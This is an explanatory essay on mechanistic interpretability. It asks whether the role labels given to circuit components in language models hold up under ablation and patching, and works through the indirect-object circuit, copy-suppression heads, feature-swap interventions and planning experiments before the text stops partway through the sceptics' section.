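# Do Circuit Interpretations of Neural Networks Match What Ablations and Interventions Show?

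## What a causal subgraph claims and how ablation tests it

Circuit analysis is one of the main methods of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as matching a verb to its subject in a language model, finds a small set of the network's parts that seems to produce it, and describes what each part does. The parts and the connections between them form a circuit, or causal subgraph. The description of a part, such as "detects plural subjects" or "promotes country names", is its label.

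Researchers usually check circuits by ablation, which means removing a part's signal, or replacing it with the signal the part gives on other text, and recording how the output changes. The results do not always match the labels given to the parts. Removing a path labelled as promoting one kind of word may make a few of the expected words less likely and make unrelated words more likely. Researchers disagree about whether such mismatches are artifacts of the method or a sign that the labels are wrong. Much of the disagreement is about what a circuit explanation claims and what an ablation measures.

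### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At the last token, for example, a head computes a weight for every token so far and brings in a weighted mix of information from their positions. The MLP processes each position separately. It maps the vector to a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back to the original size.

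Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as the starting vector plus everything that any part has added so far:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

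This sum makes circuit analysis feasible. If the rescaling factor is held fixed, each logit is also a sum, and a researcher can calculate how much a given head contributed to it. Probabilities do not split up this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. A single logit can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probabilities, so researchers often measure the difference between two logits.

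The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. A gap of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

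### The network as a computation graph

A network can be drawn as a graph in which each head and each MLP layer is a node, and an edge connects two nodes when the output of one forms part of the input of the other. Because all nodes read from the same stream, each has an edge to every node in later layers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small part of this graph that still connects the input to the logits. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for the Mary-and-John task with 26 heads in seven groups, which uses 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

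Nothing in the network dictates that nodes must be heads. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use single neurons. Others use learned features, because a head or a neuron often responds to several unrelated things and so resists any short label. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained for this purpose, rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

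x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + error

Each direction v_i is a feature, f_i(x) is how strongly it is active on this input (zero for most features), and b is a constant. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses these features as nodes in the graph. It rightly gives the error its own nodes too, because the error accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, the small model studied. A related tool, the transcoder, is trained to replace an MLP layer's computation, also using a few active features. A cross-layer transcoder writes its output to several layers. Graphs built from features can have many nodes, so researchers commonly merge those that seem similar into a supernode with one label.

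Circuits also differ in scope. Some describe a task, averaged over hundreds of similar prompts. Others describe a single prompt, and the model may well use different features on the next one.

### Two claims in one explanation

Hanna and colleagues observe that most circuit studies first use interventions to find the components that contribute to a behaviour, then interpret the role of each. Researchers therefore claim both that these nodes and edges produce the behaviour and that each node has the meaning or role they assign to it.

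In the Mary-and-John circuit, the claim about production is that 26 heads produce most of the behavior. The claims about meaning are far more specific: "Duplicate Token Heads" detect that "John" has already appeared, "S-Inhibition Heads" turn attention away from "John", and "Name Mover Heads" copy the remaining name to the output.

A researcher can be right about one claim and wrong about the other. The same circuit contains induction heads, which earlier work had described as continuing repeated sequences, so that if B followed A earlier, the heads make B more likely when A appears again. Wang and colleagues found that in this circuit, the heads' output mainly marks the position of the repeated name. Someone who found the right heads but assumed they were continuing a sequence would have identified the circuit correctly but misdescribed how it works. The reverse can also happen. A researcher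 may correctly describe a feature as active only on plural nouns, even though the model's answer on a given prompt does not depend on that feature.

Benchmarks have begun to test these claims separately. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) evaluates methods for locating circuits separately from methods for locating concepts. A circuit method does well if changing everything outside its circuit barely alters the output. A concept method does well if changing a concept in a proposed model of the task has the same effect as changing the matching component in the network. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own results, noting that even a statistically solid effect from a small set of heads does not establish the interpretation's "semantic correctness".

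### Where the labels come from

The most common way to label a node is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the node is most active, and look for what they have in common. For dictionaries of tens of thousands of features, another language model does this last step. The main alternative is to multiply the node's output vector by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens whose logits the vector would raise or lower most. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature whose top tokens are all variants of the closing parenthesis. The two methods sometimes agree, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures their agreement as the fraction of a feature's most activating tokens that are also among the tokens its vector raises most.

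Neither procedure intervenes on the network. The list of passages shows a correlation between text and activity, but not what the output would have been had the activity been different. The list of tokens comes from reading weights, and it describes what the vector would do if it went straight to the output without later layers reacting to it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) therefore class the reading of weights as correlative. They contrast it with a procedure that does intervene, by forcing the feature to a high value and recording which logits move.

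In their main example, a feature is active on text about business and competition, and amplifying it pushes the output towards war. The two topics are related (trade war, bidding war), but a label based only on the inputs would have missed war. To see how common the problem is, they amplified a feature, had the model generate text, and asked a judge model which of three sets of texts matched the feature's description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time using descriptions based on the most activating inputs, and 56.5% of the time using descriptions based on the tokens the feature promotes. Both results are better than chance, but neither kind of label is reliable enough to accept before an intervention has tested it.

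Some labels pass such a test fairly well. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined a feature whose output weights pointed to the token "board", then ablated the feature over 10 million tokens of text. Of the total increase in the model's error, 82% occurred where "board" was the next token. The label came before the ablation, so the ablation could have shown it to be wrong.

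### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a node's activation with something else and lets the rest of the network run on. What the "something else" should be is a choice:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to the node's average over some set of texts.
- **Resample ablation** sets it to the value the node takes on another prompt.

Wang and colleagues found that switching a node off by setting it to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the node's usual average as a sort of constant. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only what varies across the reference texts, so what it removes depends on which texts are chosen. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the information that some name stood at a position but removed the information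 that a name had occurred twice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) documents that these choices can shift a circuit's score considerably.

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter copies an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching detects only nodes that handle the difference between the landmarks. A node that only indicates that a place name should follow has the same value in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it.

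In this example, the Colosseum prompt is clean and the Louvre prompt is corrupted. Copying corrupted values into the clean run ("noising") shows which nodes are necessary, because the behaviour breaks if it depends on the clean value there. Copying clean values into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows which nodes are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Neither property implies the other. If a node C fires only when both A and B do, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring either one alone achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising misses both. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both and noising misses both.

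Denoising can also overstate the role of a node in a late layer, because the restored activation already includes the results of everything upstream. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda use, a head carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words to produce "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the circuit also needs the head.

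All of these operations measure importance. Patching can also test meaning if the researcher uses the label to predict the patched output and then checks that the actual output matches. This procedure is called an interchange intervention.

"The effect" of a node can mean its direct effect or its total effect. The direct effect is what the node itself adds to a logit, calculated by multiplying its output vector by the unembedding row for that token. The total effect is how much the logit changes when we ablate the node and let every later part respond. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) matches these to two ways of measuring importance, with the reading of weights giving the direct effect and ablation giving the total. The two can differ a good deal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to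 the logit of the correct token, but whose ablation lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later parts make up the other 0.3. Some older papers use "direct" differently. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early application of these ideas to neurons and attention heads, the "direct" effect is the part of the effect of changing the input text that does not pass through the component under study.

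### Scoring a circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour is left. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, typically the average logit difference. Write m(M) for its value in the full model M, m(∅) for its value with every node ablated, and m(C) for its value with only the circuit C intact. The faithfulness score, in the form used by Marks and colleagues, is

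F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model reaches a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. Then F = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of the logit difference that full ablation removes.

High faithfulness shows that the circuit can support the behaviour. It does not show how much the intact model depends on it, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) stresses, because parts elsewhere may be able to do the same work. So there is a companion score, completeness, which ablates the circuit itself and keeps the rest. With C̄ for everything outside the circuit:

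Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If ablating the circuit leaves a logit difference of 0.85, the completeness score is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. Lower completeness scores are better in the convention that Arora and colleagues follow, where a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

The two scores detect different failures. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one. Either circuit alone has a faithfulness of 1, but ablating it changes nothing, so its completeness score is also 1, the worst result. A single node that the model cannot do without fails differently. Ablating it destroys the behaviour, which gives a completeness score near 0, but the node cannot produce the behaviour by itself with all its inputs ablated, so its faithfulness is also near 0.

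Papers define faithfulness and completeness differently. Wang and colleagues report faithfulness as the gap in performance between the circuit and the full model. Their circuit falls short by 0.46 out of 3.56, so it retains 87% of the performance. Their completeness test is much stricter than the formula above, because it requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly after any set of heads is removed from both. A search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the gap reached 3.09, nearly the whole effect. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for, so a higher value is better.

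F can also exceed 1, because some nodes push the model away from the right answer and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. Mueller and colleagues therefore split the measure into two versions. One rewards circuits that perform well, and the other penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, upward or downward. The second is better suited to explaining what the model does.

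According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. Circuits that people label by hand can explain far less. For example, Marks and colleagues chose an 86-node circuit for verb agreement across a relative clause because they wanted one small enough to annotate. Its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it covers about a fifth of the behaviour. Larger circuits from the same method did much better.

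Neither formula includes the nodes' labels. In the circuit with F = 0.8, swapping the labels of any two nodes, or replacing every label with a random word, would not change the values 4.0, 0.5 and 3.3 or the score. Faithfulness and completeness are evidence about which nodes produce the behaviour. A paper that reports a high F and then presents a labelled diagram has tested only the selection of nodes, not their labels.

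### Reading the direction of a change

To test a node's label, one ablates the node and checks which tokens' logits rise or fall. A drop in a token's logit means the node was promoting that token, and a rise means the node was suppressing it.

Wang and colleagues applied this rule to the difference between the logits for "Mary", the correct answer, and "John". Patching any of three late-layer heads in GPT-2 small greatly reduced this difference, so these heads had been favoring "Mary". Patching two others greatly increased it, so the researchers named them "Negative Name Mover Heads". They speculate that such heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

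The rule lets us predict the effect of ablating a node from its label. If a node "promotes country names", ablating it should lower the logits of country names and leave those of other tokens roughly unchanged. If the logits of some country names rise, the node was suppressing those names, and the label is at best incomplete.

The rule holds for logits but can mislead with probabilities. If there are only three possible tokens, with logits of 3, 1 and 1, their probabilities are about 79%, 11% and 11%. Ablating a node that only added 2 to the first logit brings all three probabilities to 33%. The other two probabilities triple, even though the node had no effect on those tokens' logits. Logit differences can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that simply damages the model may increase the logit difference in favour of the right answer, because it lowers the logit of a wrong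 answer that the corrupted prompt had made very likely. They advise checking the individual logits as well.

Saying that a node "suppresses" a token also requires a reference value for the node. The claim means that the token's logit is lower than it would be with the node set to its average value (mean ablation) or to its value from the other prompt (resample ablation). Ablation measures the node's total effect, so the suppression may come from later components that respond to the node, even if the node's own output vector directly raises the logit.

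## The case that interventions confirm the roles given to nodes

Researchers who build circuits mostly treat a label as a hypothesis. If they call a head a "name mover", they should expect it to attend to names, and they should expect the logit of the attended name to fall when they ablate the head. Both results should also hold on sentences they didn't use to choose the label. If these predictions hold, the label has passed a test it could have failed. If any of them fails, the researchers look for a label that fits both the old and new results.

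On this view, an ablation that contradicts a label is a normal part of research and no reason to stop labelling. But labels must be specific enough for an experiment to refute, and the replacement for a failed label must predict something that nobody had yet measured. The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small is the best test of this approach, because other researchers later re-examined one of its heads and changed the label.

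### Assigning roles in the Mary-and-John circuit

The task is called indirect object identification, since "Mary" is the indirect object of "John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with common first names, places and objects. GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences. Wang and colleagues argue that the heads roughly follow a simple procedure that solves the task: find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

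They worked backwards from the logits with a technique they call path patching. It measures what one head sends to a chosen destination while blocking every route that runs through other heads:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and record all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the chosen head set to its value from the copy and all other heads frozen at their original values. Record the input that the destination would receive.
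3. Run the original sentence a last time, give the destination that recorded input, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference between the two names.

A large drop means the head was sending the destination something the task needs. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Path patching to the logits picked out the three late-layer heads that favour "Mary". From the last token, these heads give on average 59% of their attention to the right name. The researchers hypothesised that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this outside the task. They took the model's early representation of a name, passed it through a head's output weights as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three heads, against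 less than 20% for an average head. The label "Name Mover Heads" is based on this test as much as on the patching.

The next destination was the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where those heads attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered here. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", hence "S-Inhibition Heads", where S stands for the subject, John. Wang and colleagues then asked what information these heads pass on. It could be the identity of the repeated name, the position where it first occurred, or both. They built sentences in which each signal was kept or reversed, or in which the name was replaced at random, and patched the four heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The logit differences were as follows:

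| | Position signal kept | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name signal kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name signal random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The two effects roughly add up, and the position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. This is stronger evidence for a role than an ordinary ablation could give, because the researchers changed the content of the signals and the model's answer reversed as the label implies.

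The same method identified the heads that supply the position. Two "Duplicate Token Heads" attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads attend to the token just after the first "John", with help from "Previous Token Heads". Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the inhibition heads, while patching them from sentences with other names in the same positions caused less than 8% of it. The remaining groups are the two negative heads and the backup heads, which take over name-moving when the main name movers are ablated.

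The evidence for these roles comes from the experiments on copying, position and attention. The circuit's overall score of 87% does little to support the roles, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well. Others have since re-tested the 87% score with different kinds of ablation.

The roles also helped to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the insertion. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The inhibition heads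 also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

A more demanding test is whether a role carries over to another task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied the inhibition and mover roles to a task about the colours of objects, which GPT-2 medium gets right only 49.6% of the time. The paper proposed that the mover heads were copying there too, but that the inhibition heads were not steering them away from the wrong colours. If so, forcing the inhibition heads to supply the missing signal should repair the rest of the circuit. This intervention raised performance sharply, a result that is harder to dismiss as general damage than a drop would be. The heads that had mattered most to the logits beforehand also tended to gain most in their contribution to the answer, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

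### The heads that lowered the right answer

The two "Negative Name Mover Heads" did not fit the simple account of the circuit because they work against "Mary", the correct answer. These heads, head 7 of layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 of layer 11, attend to "Mary" much as the name movers do. Wang and colleagues found that their effect held beyond a few sentences. When they reversed the sign of the output weights, these heads passed the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The name therefore accurately described what the heads did on the task, but it did not explain why training would produce a head that works against the correct answer.

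*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) solved most of the puzzle by studying L10H7 on ordinary text. The head's new label is copy suppression, because when earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, early layers tend to predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction.

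This explains the old result without assuming that L10H7 suppresses answers because they are correct. In the Mary-and-John sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the sentence, so L10H7 suppresses it. The correct answer to this task happens to be a copy, but on much other text the copied token is wrong, and suppressing it improves the model's predictions.

The label also implies that L10H7 should push less against "Mary" once the name movers are ablated, because the prediction it suppresses is weaker. Wang and colleagues had seen this but could not explain it. Both negative heads became less negative after the ablation, and L10H7 came to favour "Mary" slightly. Copy suppression also covers a behaviour that earlier researchers had described separately, in which some heads make the token that would continue a repeated sequence less likely. L10H7 ranked first in GPT-2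 small on measures of both behaviours.

McDougall and colleagues then tested both parts of the label, suppression and attention, partly by reading weights. For suppression, they calculated the logits L10H7 would add if it attended to only one token. This gave a table with a column for each attended token and a row for each token whose logit might change. Copy suppression requires each token's effect on its own logit to be strongly negative. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, that effect was among the ten most negative of the roughly 50,000 entries in its column. The exceptions were largely function words such as "of" and "the", which there is little reason for early layers to copy.

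This calculation does not depend on a choice of prompts, so a lucky choice cannot explain the result. But it assumes that the head attends to a single position carrying information about a single token, which may not hold in real text. The researchers therefore searched OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, for cases in which L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of them, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. This is only slightly below the 84.70% calculated from the weights, which suggests that the calculation describes the head's ordinary behaviour fairly well.

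For attention, they tested which token L10H7 would attend to most if the model's current prediction were a single word. In 95.72% of cases, the best match was that same word. The match was weaker when they replaced the prediction with the word's own embedding, so the head does more than match a word to itself.

The ablation test reverses the usual procedure. Instead of removing the supposed function, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else. They kept L10H7's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and within that output they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. The rest they replaced with averages. They then compared the model's predictions with its normal ones using the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical:

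Effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_removed is the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect is mean-ablated, and D_kept is the average divergence when only copy suppression is kept. D_kept was 23.1% of D_removed, so copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the effect. In the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the output most, it accounted for 88.1%.

The share explained falls from 76.9% to 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error). Many other late heads also score above 50% when either half of the procedure is applied alone, so a moderately high score is not distinctive, although L10H7 scored highest. The label describes what the head does better than it describes when the head does it. When the researchers recalculated the head's attention using only the direction that represents the predicted token, they recovered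 25% of the effect. Adding related words and corrections fitted for each token raised this to 61%.

They also found that the label was too narrow. When the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not first, the token suppressed most was usually closely related to it. For example, when the head attended to "prisons", it suppressed "prison" most. They suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better name.

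If researchers can change a node's label after every failed test, no test can prove them wrong. The copy suppression label largely avoids this problem because, unlike an exception added to the old label, it led to new predictions about the whole vocabulary and ordinary web text. The original experiments on the negative heads had not examined either, and most of the predictions held.

### Replacing Texas with California

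The best-known interventions on learned features, rather than heads, are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to draw a separate graph for each prompt, then grouped similar features by hand into labelled supernodes.

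Given a prompt for "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the model outputs "Austin". A model could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or through a memorised link between the two cities. The graph contains both routes. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by forcing each supernode to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". The model's answers also changed in ways that fit the labels. With "Dallas" suppressed, it named other state capitals, and with "say a capital" suppressed, it gave completions that were not capitals.

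The swap experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Damage to the circuit might have stopped the model from answering "Austin", but it would hardly have made the model name California's capital. Swaps with places other than US states also worked, though some needed stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states.

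Other swaps had equally specific effects. A group of features active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in academic citations, where the model was calculating the publication year from a journal's volume number and founding date. Replacing that group with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which correctly ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "antonym" features in English, French and Chinese prompts with "synonym" features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time. This required raising the substituted features above their normal activation. The researchers used six times the normal level, and the switch generally happened at about four times.

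The researchers fixed the labels and groupings before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not have fitted a label to the result. But they selected the prompts because the graphs were interesting. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call the published cases a biased sample. They did not preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison. The Dallas experiment is therefore strong evidence about the Dallas prompt but weak evidence about how often labels are right. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives better evidence on that question because its test is larger. In the small model Gemma-2 2B, 72.8% of 2,450 swaps between states redirected the answer, compared with 0.7% when matched random features were used.

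The rabbit example has slightly broader support because Lindsey and colleagues also tested other poems. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the second line in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They interpret this as planning, although they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

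### Stating the conditions first

"Planning" is the kind of label that critics distrust, because it is easy to apply and hard to refute. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, respond by setting out two conditions before any experiment. A feature counts as representing a plan only if

- it causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later (forward planning), and
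- it causes the model to produce earlier words that make room for it (backward planning).

The second condition is the more important test of planning. Suppose a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin", and ablating that representation prevents "Austin" from appearing later. This meets the first condition but not the second. The model would have written "is" next anyway, so it didn't choose that word to lead to "Austin".

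Their simplest task meets both needs. "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant", and the model has to choose "an" before it produces the noun. They wrote 458 sentences of this kind, 360 in which the choice was between "is" and "are", and 411 in Spanish with "el" or "la", and ran them on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A program selected the planning features by a fixed rule, so nobody could keep only the features that happened to behave well. A feature qualified if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either raised the logit of the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating passages.

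Hanna and Ameisen then set the planning features to zero on sentences a model got right, and multiplied them by five on sentences it got wrong. If the label is correct, the first change should hurt performance and the second should help. Both did so on sentences that need "an", where the boost helped dramatically, but almost nothing happened on sentences that need "a". They suggest that "a" is far more common and serves as the default, so a model needs to use the coming noun only to override it. This explanation is plausible, though the two conditions did not imply it beforehand. The other English task showed the same pattern, with effects only where the rarer "is" was correct.

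As a control, they intervened on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but boosting them never improved performance. A second control tested whether the "accountant" feature might raise "an" directly, because its output vector happens to point that way, with no intermediate step that chooses an article. They boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, and the boost then hurt performance as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an", as the labelled graph had indicated.

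The interventions did not confirm the label on every task. They had little effect on the Spanish sentences, mainly because the rule found few planning features there, and the models were poor at the task anyway. The failure on rhyming couplets was more interesting. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and built up to 100 circuits per model from couplets the model had rhymed successfully. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and injected those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, so the features did control a word that came much later.

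But the model had not written the rest of the line to suit the new rhyme. The researchers tested this by removing the last word from lines written with and without the injection, and asking the model to finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often in each. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models choose a rhyme ahead of time but show no strong signs of working backwards from it. Under a looser definition, they could have reported planning in poems, as Lindsey and colleagues had done for a different, more capable model.

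Hanna and Ameisen applied the same standard to a claim that did not come from circuits. Other researchers had trained classifiers to predict, from a model's activations at the end of a prompt, which animal it would introduce in the next sentence of a story, and had treated the classifiers' success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this and obtained fairly accurate classifiers for some models. They then copied all the activations at that position from one prompt into another. The second story gained the first one's animal in under 10% of cases. The activations contained information about the animal, but replacing them seldom changed which animal appeared, so the intervention did not support calling that information a "plan".

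### What this view concedes

Supporters of circuit labels do not claim that every role in a published diagram is equally well supported. Wang and colleagues say that they ran out of time for several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads, and that they do not know how the induction heads produce a position signal. They did not investigate the MLP layers, even though the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is ablated. McDougall and colleagues cannot say precisely when copy suppression in L10H7 switches on or how strong it will be.

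A label can also be right in one setting and misleading in another. "Negative name mover" was a fair summary of what L10H7 does on sentences about Mary and John, but a poor guide to what it does on the rest of the training data. Similarly, one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph is active mainly on text about law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning is irrelevant to finding Austin, but it could matter a great deal on another prompt. The supernode label "Texas" covers only the part of the meaning that the researchers think contributes to the answer.

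The method guarantees some apparent confirmations. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer while they intervene, so direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. They acknowledge that this agreement is trivial and give most weight to changes in the model's output. Many of the interventions also push features far outside their normal range. Multiplying a feature by five or six, or forcing it below zero, shows what it can make the model do. Setting the feature to zero is better evidence of how much the model relies on it at its usual strength.

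The hardest cases for this view are features that behave like L10H7 but have no equivalent explanation yet. Lindsey and colleagues often found late-layer features that are active just before a certain word but lower its logit. The Dallas graph has one for "Austin". Someone who labelled it from the passages that activate it most might well call it "say Austin", and would then be surprised when suppressing it made "Austin" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of the exact role and do not know why the features are so common.

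## The case that the subgraphs do not explain the output

Sceptics about circuits argue that the graphs do not explain the output, though they accept much of the evidence for individual feature labels. They agree that a feature labelled "closing parentheses" may well be active where a parenthesis is due, and that ablating it may lower the correct logit. In their view, a reader should also be able to trace the output backwards and learn at each step why the next node was active, until someone could write out the whole account as a short program. In the graphs they have examined, many nodes look relevant, but the edges between them add little, and the reader still cannot tell why the model produced the output.

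The graphs that prompted this complaint came from the method of Marks and colleagues, whose verb-agreement circuits appeared earlier.

### How the method builds a graph

The method needs a sparse autoencoder for each attention output, MLP output and residual stream vector in the model. The features and the error term together equal the original activation, so substituting them does not change the model's output. The substitution makes each feature and error term a node that a researcher can alter separately.

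**Node score.** Take "The teacher" as the clean prompt and "The teachers" as the other prompt, and let m be log P("are") − log P("is"). The score of a node a is the effect on m of patching it from the other prompt:

IE(a) = m(clean prompt, with a set to a_other) − m(clean prompt)

An exact answer would take a separate run of the model for every node, so the method estimates it from the gradient, the rate at which m changes as a changes:

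IE(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_other − a_clean)

Suppose a "plural noun" feature is 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and m rises by 0.5 for each unit of the feature. The estimated effect on m is then 1.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node. The method assumes a constant rate of change, and it understates the effects of some nodes in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore average the gradient over ten points between the two values. They then average each node's estimate over many pairs of prompts and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

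**Edge score.** An earlier node u can affect a later node d directly or through nodes in between. If changing u raises d by 5 in total, and 3 of that passes through an intermediate node, the edge from u to d should get credit only for the remaining 2. The method corrects for these indirect paths by holding all intermediate nodes at their clean values while it calculates how u changes d. It then multiplies by the effect of d on m:

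edge(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u, intermediate nodes fixed) × (u_other − u_clean)

A second threshold removes the weak edges. Researchers then label the remaining features by hand.

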